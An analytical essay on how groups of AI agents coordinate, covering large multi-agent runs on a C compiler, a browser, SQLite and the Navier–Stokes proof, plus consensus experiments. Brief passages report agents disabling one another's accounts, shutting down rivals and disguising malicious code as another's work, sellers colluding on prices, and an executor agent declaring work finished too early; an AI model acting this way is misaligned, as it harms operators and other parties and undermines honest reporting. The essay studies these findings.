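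Mechanisms that change what agents can see or do have also worked better than instructions that only describe an organisation. For example, Relic's enforced rules more than doubled the number of tasks that pairs of Opus 4.6 agents solved. This helps explain why labelling an agent as accountable can have no effect in one system and a large effect in another.

Agents can learn some of these mechanisms through training, so people may not have to design them. *s3* (2026) reports that groups of copies of one model, trained together without set roles or communication structures, did better than the best of the same number of separate agents. The separate agents had matching training and token budgets, so this result supports self-organisation more strongly than Dochkina's 14%. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) trained agents to decide which of them should act at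 each turn, without a central coordinator. Adding agents after training improved the results on crafting tasks. In Mintzberg's terms, joint training resembles standardised skills, because the agents learn beforehand what to expect of one another.

Better models may also need less structure. In Dochkina's test, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when it could choose its own role, while GLM-5 did better with fixed roles. The strongest models of late 2026 are well ahead of both, and of the models in *OrgAgent* and the simulated town, so a hierarchy that helped the older models could hinder newer ones.

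## Reports of runs with 16 to 10,000 agents

The controlled experiments were short, but the largest jobs companies have given to groups of agents took days or weeks. The companies rarely repeated them. The fullest accounts come from the companies themselves, which know what went wrong but also sell the models and tools involved.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|---|
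| Company | Anthropic | Cursor | OpenAI |
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Agents at once | 16 | about 2,000 at the peak | about 10,000 |
| Time | two weeks | about a week for the longest run | 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and check the proof |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | several million dollars, by an outside estimate | several million dollars |
| How agents shared the work | each claimed tasks in shared files | planners created tasks for workers | separate groups, with messages inside each |
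| Main check | test suites and building Linux | the Rust compiler and screenshots | the proof checker Lean |

### A C compiler by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C in 100,000 lines of Rust. A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini used no orchestrator and gave the agents no way to message one another.

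Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by putting a text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, submitted its own and deleted the claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. After each task, a new session started with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches. The run took nearly 2,000 sessions. If the agents worked around the clock, a session lasted a little under three hours on average and cost about $10.

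Having each agent claim a task worked well while there were many separate tasks. At first hundreds of tests were failing, and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was in effect one giant task, and claiming tasks no longer helped. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

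Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent could hand more files back to GCC until it found the cause. Suppose 50 files expose faults and each agent tests a random 2% of all files. Each agent's selection then contains one faulty file on average, and two agents rarely get the same one. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler had compiled two particular files, and the agents needed a further search to find these pairs.

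The work could be divided among the agents again because Carlini had redesigned the test, not because the agents had reorganised themselves. Carlini says that most of the effort went into the tests and other feedback around the agents. The group had no orchestrator, but Carlini organised it, partly by giving some agents special jobs such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or criticising its design.

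The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It relied on GCC for one early stage of booting on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

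Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but attempts to fix the compiler's remaining limitations brought the problem back. This suggests that the agents were close to the most complicated program they could manage.

### Equal agents, then planners and workers

Cursor's browser project started similarly, but its agents had much more trouble claiming tasks. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents were originally equals and that each recorded what it was doing in one shared file, which it had to lock before making changes. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

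These figures give a rough value for *a*, the contention coefficient in Gunther's law, which is otherwise hard to find for agents. If waiting was the only thing that slowed the agents, *a* was between about 0.3 and 0.47. In that case, however many agents were added, together they could not have done more than about three and a half times the work of one.

Carlini's agents claimed tasks without getting stuck in this way, probably because each task had its own file. An agent that forgot to delete its claim would have blocked only that task, while one of Cursor's agents could hold up all the others. Cursor's problem is therefore evidence against that particular lock more than against equal agents.

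Cursor then removed the lock, letting agents read the file freely and rejecting a change only if the file had been altered since the agent read it. This ended the queue, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems. A second account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, attributes this to the lack of structure, which left no agent responsible for big tasks. Small changes may also have been a sensible response to the risk, which Simon's first watchmaker also faced, of losing a large piece of unfinished work.

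Cursor then gave agents different roles, and needed several attempts to get these right:

- In the first version, a planner wrote a complete plan, an executor assigned its parts to workers, and a judge decided whether to go round again. This was much better, but each round had to wait for the slowest worker, and agents could not change a bad plan halfway through.
- In the second, one executor planned and supervised continuously. It had to explore the code, create tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the job was done. It started to stop other agents, do the work itself and declare the project finished too early.
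- In the last, a planner divides the project and can appoint subplanners for parts of it, who can appoint their own. Planners write no code. Workers each complete one task on their own copy of the code, without talking to other workers, and send a single report to the planner that asked for it. The report includes any doubts and discoveries as well as the result.

The last design has several layers, like a company, but Cursor removed two controls that many companies would have kept. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everybody's work. It became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, and the workers could handle merge conflicts themselves. The other was a rule that the program had to be free of errors after every change. One typing mistake could then stop the whole group, because many agents would try to fix it at once and get in one another's way. Cursor instead tolerated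 a small, steady rate of errors and relied on agents to fix them soon.

Lin says the models had not been trained to work in this arrangement, and takes this as a sign that it is emergent. That seems to give the agents too much credit, because Cursor's engineers imposed the arrangement after the agents had failed to coordinate as equals. The agents' success at merging without an integrator is better evidence of self-organisation.

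The 2,000 agents running at the peak were perhaps seven groups of about 300, all contributing to the same program. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that each machine ran about 300 agents, and that Cursor had divided the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions and machine. One group worked on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. People made this first and largest division of the work, but once a group had started, they could only stop it, not steer it.

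The agents sometimes responded to one another without instructions. One needed a JavaScript engine that others were still writing, so it temporarily used an existing one called QuickJS, as human developers also do.

### What outside readers found in the browser

Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). The blogger checked the 100 most recent changes and could not find a version that compiled cleanly. Recent changes had also been merged while automatic checks were failing.

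This is partly what one would expect if agents keep adding small errors and fixing them, since most versions can then be broken even while the program improves. Lin later wrote that such a system needs a separate branch where an agent regularly takes a snapshot and repairs it before release. Cursor first published the code without a repaired version, so the criticism was fair, but it did not show that the agents had produced nothing useful.

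Cursor soon added build instructions, and the browser then partly worked. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Simon Willison reports that he built the browser and used it to open Google's home page and his own blog. Both pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated FastRender's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. Changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The company estimated that the code represented about 110 person-years of work, but that probably includes work the agents did not do. Buntz's *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (2026) found that a count of 3.16 million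 lines included third-party code, test material and the agents' notes.

Buntz reports that Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti" and said its design could never support a real browser engine. Terzian supported using AI to build one, but with people involved at every level and agents adding features by following patterns that experts had approved.

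Poor coordination would be expected to produce low modularity, since workers who know only their own task cannot see that others have solved the same problem. Vague instructions are another possible cause. Lin blames them for some of the defects, because they led agents to implement obscure features and to settle on a design that could not grow into a full browser. In a later run, agents divided the program into many self-contained packages. The code was badly broken for a few days, but after it recovered, the agents worked several times as fast as before, partly because they spent less time waiting for it to compile.

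### A second design on the same task

Cursor returned to the problem in July 2026 with a comparison of an old and a new version of its system. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes how each version tried to rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, with the same models and the same amount of time. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents about this test.

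The difference was largest when the model Grok 4.5 filled every role:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted in two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 in under two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |
| Queries answered correctly after four hours | Cursor had stopped the run | 80% |

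The old system had about one conflict per change, and its conflict rate was still rising when Cursor stopped it. It would still have looked better than the new system to anyone who judged the agents by their activity.

Many of the conflicts came from planners. Two planners might unknowingly design the same thing in different ways, or knowingly keep reversing each other's changes. In the new system, a planner has to make sure that no two of its subordinates decide the same question. Agents record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it that the compiler checks. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts. When a file gets too long, software blocks further changes until an outside agent splits it.

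Cursor also found that agents were reluctant to change core code that others relied on. It now lets them break such code deliberately if they leave a comment explaining why. Agents whose work depended on the old version get a compiler error, find the comment and adapt, so the agent making the change doesn't have to work out beforehand whom to inform.

These are designed structures, and software enforces several of them. The experiment therefore counts against the view that good models need little structure, at least for the models of mid-2026. But Cursor changed many things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which changes mattered. Better models also reduced the difference between the old and new systems. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, the old system eventually passed every test too.

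Coordination's share of a budget can be a misleading measure of how much coordination a group does. In the cheapest run, Opus 4.8 did the planning and the inexpensive Composer 2.5 did the work. The run cost $1,339, of which the workers accounted for only $411, so planning took 69% of the money. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the run cost $10,565 and planning took 11%. Planning took a larger share in the first run because the workers were cheaper, not because the group was more bureaucratic.

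### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and explains how agents found the proof.

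On 1 September 2026, OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could communicate within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that smooth flows never break down, and others tried to prove that they can.

One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and told them about the Euler result. Partway through, it switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

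The company encouraged the groups to try different approaches and at first kept them apart. It later used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computation cost several million dollars. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) puts the cost of all 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote, across every problem, at $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rates, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which is consistent with Bubeck's estimate. However,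 the agents used a different, unreleased model, and the calculation leaves out the text they read.

In working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages. Dividing the totals gives some idea of how much they communicated:

- 2.7 million messages among 10,000 agents is about 270 per agent.
- Over 88 hours, that is about three messages per agent per hour.
- 130 billion tokens for 2.7 million messages is about 48,000 tokens per message.

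The last figure is all the text an agent wrote for each message it sent, about 48,000 tokens, or roughly the length of a short book. Most of that was presumably reasoning, calculation and drafts of proofs. The first two figures are less certain because agents joined at different times and the totals may include smaller groups that also worked on Navier–Stokes.

The agents cannot all have read every message. If every message had gone to all 10,000 agents, each would have received about 30,000 an hour, or more than eight a second. If each message had a single recipient, at least 94% of the roughly 50 million pairs of agents never communicated directly. Either way, most agents must have had little information about what most of the others were doing.

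Three messages an hour would be far too few for people writing one program together. The low rate is less of a problem in a search for a proof or for security flaws, because one agent's dead end does not hold up the others. But it does not prove that the agents hardly depended on one another, because a single message with the missing step of an argument can matter more than many progress reports.

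### Thin structure or a research organisation

The run had far less management than a company of the same size would have. OpenAI describes nothing like the 1,111 managers in the earlier hierarchy example. According to ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick sees the run as a sign that agents are quickly learning to organise themselves.

OpenAI's staff nevertheless made many of the decisions that the head of a research laboratory would make. They chose the problems, set up teams with opposite assignments, moved staff to the most promising project and decided when the teams should share results. Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes the researcher Dan Roberts, who compared their role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". In Galbraith's terms, the teams were self-contained units, and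 Codex and the staff provided the liaison between them.

Keeping the groups apart was an organisational choice too. When everyone shares everything immediately, all the agents can end up pursuing an attractive early idea, including those that would have found a better one. Delaying sharing wastes effort on approaches that another group has already found hopeless. The agents searching for exotic electronic materials seemed to benefit from sharing results early, so the best time to share may depend on the problem.

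The structure between the groups therefore came from people, and it was simple but important. OpenAI does not say whether the agents inside the group of 10,000 formed teams, chose leaders or divided the problem among themselves, so it is much less clear how far they could organise themselves. If a few hundred of them acted as managers, the run would look much more like a company than it does now.

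### What a checkable proof can replace

A proof is unusually well suited to group work because it needs only one correct chain of steps, and anyone can throw away the rest. If 9,000 agents produce nonsense and the group picks out the right argument, the nonsense has wasted money but does not weaken the proof. In a game or a browser, by contrast, every accepted change becomes part of the product, and one bad change can spoil many good ones.

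Lean makes the selection reliable because it checks every step of a proof. Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it or find out whether they agreed with one another. Quanta Magazine points out that people still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, but that is a far smaller job than checking the work of 10,000 contributors.

The commentary *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I* drew a similar conclusion from the compiler and the browser several months before the proof. It argues that agents succeed by brute force and verification, and that this works better than complex coordination. Much of this is true, since Carlini's most important intervention was a better test and the Rust compiler gave Cursor's agents constant feedback. But Cursor's 20 equal agents had the same compiler when they were getting as little done as two or three, so verification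 did not make coordination unnecessary.

A final check also comes too late to guide the search. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the finished argument into Lean. For 88 hours the agents had to decide which ideas to pursue and which partial results to believe. A plausible error could have misled hundreds of them, much as wrong tentative results misled Lesser's three speech-recognition agents. Earlier human work also narrowed the search. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built flows that break down, but only with forces that were not smooth enough.

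Outside mathematics, a test usually covers only part of what people want. In Cursor's SQLite runs with Fable 5 as the planner, for example, both the old and new systems passed the complete hidden test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908. Anyone maintaining the program would notice the difference immediately, but the test could not detect it, so a perfect score can hide a serious failure of coordination.

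A correct result also shows little about how the agents reached it. A proof checker would accept a valid proof even if an agent had broken into another computer to get it. OpenAI monitored and isolated its agents throughout the run.

### Missing comparisons and failures

None of the three projects tested a single agent or a smaller group with the same total budget for comparison, so their results don't show how much the number of agents contributed. The Euler result took about 100 agents 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes group may have used as many as 880,000 agent-hours. Perhaps the harder problem needed all of them, or perhaps 1,000 agents with the same advice would have solved it a few days later.

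Better models may explain more of these results than the way the agents were organised. Carlini had also given the compiler task to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project, whereas the one Opus 4.6 produced could. OpenAI's staff started their project partly because performance had jumped suddenly with a new model.

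The closest comparison for Cursor's browser comes from embedding-shapes, a blogger who had criticised it. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days to write a basic browser in 20,000 lines. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The smaller browser displayed Willison's blog well, apart from a missing image, and used no outside Rust libraries. The comparison is unfair to Cursor, whose agents attempted much more of what a browser does and worked without human guidance during a run. But it shows that a good screenshot doesn't prove the task needed thousands of agents.

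Companies also choose which runs to describe. If ten companies each give 5,000 agents a hard problem and one succeeds, the public will probably hear about that one. OpenAI's agents wrote about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including Euler, but its announcement gives no results for the other Millennium problems, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The missing results aren't necessarily failures, since OpenAI moved the agents off those problems early.

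Cursor has been more open than most about designs that did not work. It also reported a failure with the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lin had wanted to use for the SQLite experiment. The model went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models had produced, and it seemed more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording in the prompts. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts and did not want to adjust them for only one model, so it used the older GPT-5.5.

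## Which limits of human organisations apply to AI agents

The Navier–Stokes run had hardly any of the management that 10,000 human workers would need. Whether agents can usually do without that management depends on which limits they share with people. Some human limits barely affect agents, others affect them in a different form, and in at least one respect agents are worse off than people.

### The case against the analogy

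In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company staffed entirely by AI that can do any job a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer thousands of times, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Google's chief executive cannot oversee about 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every code change with the same plan in mind. A central model would then absorb what the copies had learned. If this worked, little of Williamson's loss of control between levels would remain. The essay concerns future systems, and Patel is only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

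*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. It starts from economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. Headquarters cannot obtain much of this knowledge, and could not process all of it anyway. AI weakens both obstacles by turning local know-how into data and by letting one decision-maker process far more of it.

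In their model, a firm has N local managers, and headquarters can process information about K of their sites. Central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ. Without headquarters, a manager could still get a fraction α of the uncoordinated return. Central ownership is then more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, the condition requires coordination to multiply the return on effort by about 12 if headquarters can process information from only ten cafés, but by only 1.2 if it can process information from all 100. Central control can still be better below these values, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give an early example from the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

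Another objection is that agents may need structure but not people to design it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that hand-written roles would give way to models trained to start other agents, divide tasks and resolve conflicts. Developers once had to tell models to think step by step, until training made the instruction unnecessary. Epoch AI expected the same to happen to prompts that specify how many agents to start and what each one does.

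Ethan Mollick used to think that organising agents would take careful construction, much like building a company. In July 2025, *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* left open whether the "bitter lesson" would apply to organisations. The lesson is Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with enough computation tend to beat systems built on human expertise. By October 2026, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick had withdrawn the earlier view, mainly because of the Navier–Stokes run, and concluded that AI can learn to organise work too. Mollick also described asking OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm ideas for a post. It started three agents without being told how many to use, and thirteen after Mollick sketched three teams in a few sentences.

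These writers agree that human organisations are a poor guide to organising AI agents, but they expect nearly opposite designs instead. Patel, like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, expects much tighter central control, while Mollick describes agents that work out their own arrangements. Which design is better for a given job probably depends on which limits of human organisations still apply to agents.

### Training newcomers and remembering

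Agents largely avoid the problem of training newcomers. Brooks's new programmers needed weeks of teaching from experienced staff, but a new copy of a model immediately has all the skills of the first and lacks only knowledge of the project. An operator can provide that knowledge in a written briefing, or can fork an existing agent, which means starting a second agent from its current state. A fork needs no briefing, but it inherits the first agent's mistakes and a partly filled context window.

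*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) adds that operators can roll agents back and replay their work. A manager who suspects that one bad meeting sent a team in the wrong direction can't rerun the month without it, but an operator of agents can do almost exactly that. This should make it much easier to find out which structure works than it was for McCallum.

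Memory is a harder problem. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents often fail to carry what they learn from one task to the next, even with a memory system. Agents can store every word exactly, but they have trouble using the record to improve their judgement. Someone who has worked on a program for two years is usually far more useful than a newcomer, whereas an agent in its thousandth session may be no better than in its first, except for what its notes add.

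Patel's central model would remove this limit by merging the experience of all the copies, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the model's weights. The agents in the compiler and browser projects had only written summaries. Without the other two methods, a company can copy an expert but can't easily combine what a thousand copies learn.

### Attention and communication speed

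Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. By 2025, models could take in between 200,000 and a million tokens at once, or up to about two thousand pages. Agents therefore have the same kind of limit as people but reach it much later. The hub in the earlier example, which had to read two million tokens an hour, would still fill a million-token window in half an hour.

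Epoch AI says one reason to use several agents is that models have limited ability to use long contexts. Longer context windows might therefore ease the coordination problem by making some groups of agents unnecessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly note that a single strong agent with good tools often does better than a group.

Agents also send text almost instantly and without copying errors. Patel expects future models to exchange internal representations directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". That seems too optimistic, because two agents can draw different conclusions from identical information. Patel also suggests that agents might do better to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because having to compress information can turn it into insight.

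Anthropic's more immediate objection is that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens of background and then uses 50,000 tokens to do the job has spent half its tokens on reading. People can spend a long time in meetings before they start a project because the work itself takes much longer. Two hours of meetings before two weeks of work add only about 2.5% to the time.

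Anthropic gives no measurements for this claim, and the ratio must vary a lot. In the Navier–Stokes run, agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so they may have spent much less on communication. Reading a token also usually costs less than writing one. Where the claim does hold, it weakens both Patel's argument and the case for an organisation chart. If handing over a job costs as much as doing it, specialist departments are less useful, and letting two agents solve the same problem separately may be cheaper than making sure only one does.

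Delay also remains a limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions will remain better when an answer is needed sooner than a message can travel. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act alone because a signal between it and Earth takes about 4 to 21 minutes each way. Agents that share code have the same problem on a smaller scale, as in the earlier staleness calculation.

### Conflicting interests

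Companies put much of their management effort into dealing with employees whose aims differ from the company's. Patel argues that a firm of AI copies would not have this problem, which is probably right for some human motives. For example, blindfolded students pulled less hard when they wrongly believed others were pulling with them, but an operator has little reason to expect the same loss of effort from copies of one model.

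Copies of the same model can still have conflicting goals if their users give them conflicting orders. In one test, three agents running on the same model had to rewrite one program in different languages. According to Anthropic, agents in that test disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. A single operator can prevent most such conflicts by giving compatible orders, which is easier than changing what employees want, but agents that work for different companies don't have a common operator to do this.

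Some conflicts arise because the rewards would draw almost anyone into them. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes Fishbanks, a game that John Sterman of MIT has run with human teams for over thirty years. Six companies fish the same ocean, and each earns more by sending more boats, but the fish recover slowly. Chopra argues that smart agents fail at coordination in the same way as people, and that better interaction helps where better reasoning doesn't. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) makes the stronger claim that more intelligence can worsen results when agents compete for scarce resources such as charging slots.

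Patel's firm would escape this trap because one owner would get all the profits and could limit the total catch. Separate firms would need something like a quota. Anthropic points out that people have developed reputation, courts and peer review to make it safer to deal with strangers, and that agents don't yet have equivalents. The analogy with human institutions is therefore stronger for agents with different owners than for agents inside a single company.

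Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers kept colluding after the researchers removed every direct channel between them. They matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

### Variety of judgement

Human teams benefit from having members who think differently. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations, even when they have a vast number of options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". This means at least 35% of all pairs of agents chose the same name. Agents picking names at random would match that often only if they had about three names to choose from.

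Anthropic saw the same tendency elsewhere. In a fiction workshop, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In a group that had to create impressive projects, over half the agents built either ray tracers, which simulate light, or compilers that compile themselves. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

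The consequences are more serious when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Constant requests would have been a reasonable tactic for one agent in an otherwise quiet system, but the tactic failed because all the agents adopted it.

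Similarity between agents also makes a vote less useful. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to 60% if the judges always make the same mistakes. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Lattimer and colleagues conclude that a team of agents built on the same or similar models has less independent judgement than a team of people.

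Agents' success at creative work is not necessarily a counterexample, because ideas can score highly for creativity on average and still be very similar to one another. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from groups of agents with 341 from human teams on six problems. On average, the agents' ideas were more creative by 1.5 standard deviations, which would put a typical one ahead of about 93% of the human ideas if the scores followed a bell curve.

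Anthropic expects more variety in real use, since agents will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. An operator can add variety by mixing models, starting agents at different times or having software assign tasks at random. It would be a mistake to remove all the similarity, because similar judgement helps when agents need to match, even though it harms them when they need to differ. For example, two agents that independently give the same function the same name don't need to exchange a message to agree on it.

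### Agreement among 1,000 agents

The best-known experiment on large groups of agents tested only whether they would settle on the same option. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) started half the agents on each of two meaningless options, labelled k and z. They then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree. Each agent chose about ten times on average. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

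Ten models took part, all from 2024 or earlier. For all but GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula gave a good estimate of the chance that an agent would choose a particular option:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the option's lead, which is 0.2 for a split of 60 to 40, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. If β is 1, an agent that sees a 60–40 split picks the more popular option about 60% of the time, so the split stays roughly the same. If β is 3.5, it does so about 80% of the time, and the majority grows.

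Larger groups need a higher β for everyone to agree. Even when all the others agree, an agent has a chance of about e<sup>−2β</sup> of choosing the other option. A group of N agents will have fewer than one such dissenter on average only if β is above half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. A thousand agents can therefore agree quickly only if each strays from a unanimous group less than about once in a thousand choices.

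For most models, β eventually fell as groups grew, so each had a largest group that could agree in a reasonable time:

| Model | Largest group able to agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000, the largest size tested |

Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, never reached agreement in groups of 50. The limit on group size rose steeply with a model's score on a general knowledge test, which supports the view that better models coordinate better. But there is little evidence for the largest groups, because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents.

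The claim that agents went "beyond human scale" is weaker still, because the researchers tested no people. They compared the agents with Dunbar's number, which concerns how many relationships a person can maintain. A thousand people who could see everybody's current vote might also settle on an arbitrary letter fairly quickly.

It is also unclear why larger groups fail. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limit comes from perception, because agents respond less to the same lead when the list is longer. De Marzo and colleagues tested simple counting and found no major difference between short and long lists, which is some evidence against this explanation. An easy test would be to give each agent the totals instead of the full list. If the limit then disappeared, a larger group would need only a counter, not a hierarchy.

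Dividing work is much harder than choosing a letter. In this experiment, either letter was acceptable, every agent could see the others' choices, and agents could succeed by copying the majority. Agents building a game together have to make different choices that fit together. If most of them are working on the shop and the rest copy them, nobody writes the combat system. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

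Following the majority can also be harmful when the options are meaningful. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, and added a term for a model's own leaning to the formula. For more than 60% of the pairs, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the opinion they would not have chosen if they had started evenly split.

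In one test, researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the added agents were removed, although no remaining agent remembered them. On another question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group, but 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50. More interestingly, a group can keep an opinion that no member remembers adopting, much as a company can keep a rule after everyone who knew the reason for it has left.

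### Learned structure and designed structure

Anthropic's statement that coordination does not follow from individual intelligence is compatible with Epoch AI's prediction. Epoch AI expected developers to train models specifically to work together, which would be unnecessary if intelligence were enough. It also limited its prediction. Groups use more tokens, so they are suited only to valuable tasks, and they bring large gains only on tasks that divide into parts with little shared context. Epoch AI thought that most economically important tasks divide this way, though it called the exact share an open problem.

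Training has produced some of what Epoch AI predicted. One example is the jointly trained groups in *s3*. Another is in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, where agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to their contributions. The agents developed specialised roles without an engineer assigning each one, though the researchers still had to design the auction. On several tasks, groups of weaker agents beat a stronger model working alone. In *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) expect the next leap in ability to come from models that learn to split up tasks and manage themselves.

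Lattimer and colleagues offer the strongest reply to Mollick. They used research on human management to design a system for solving hard mathematical problems. Agents that collaborate tend to settle on one line of reasoning too early, so the system makes them explore alternatives. It also has a team check each promising answer. With GPT-6.1 Sol, independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and the new system solved 78%. The test had only 23 problems, so these figures correspond to 8, 13 and 18 solutions, and chance may account for part of the last gain. But GPT-6.1 Sol is a recent model, so the weaknesses of 2025 models can't explain its need for structure.

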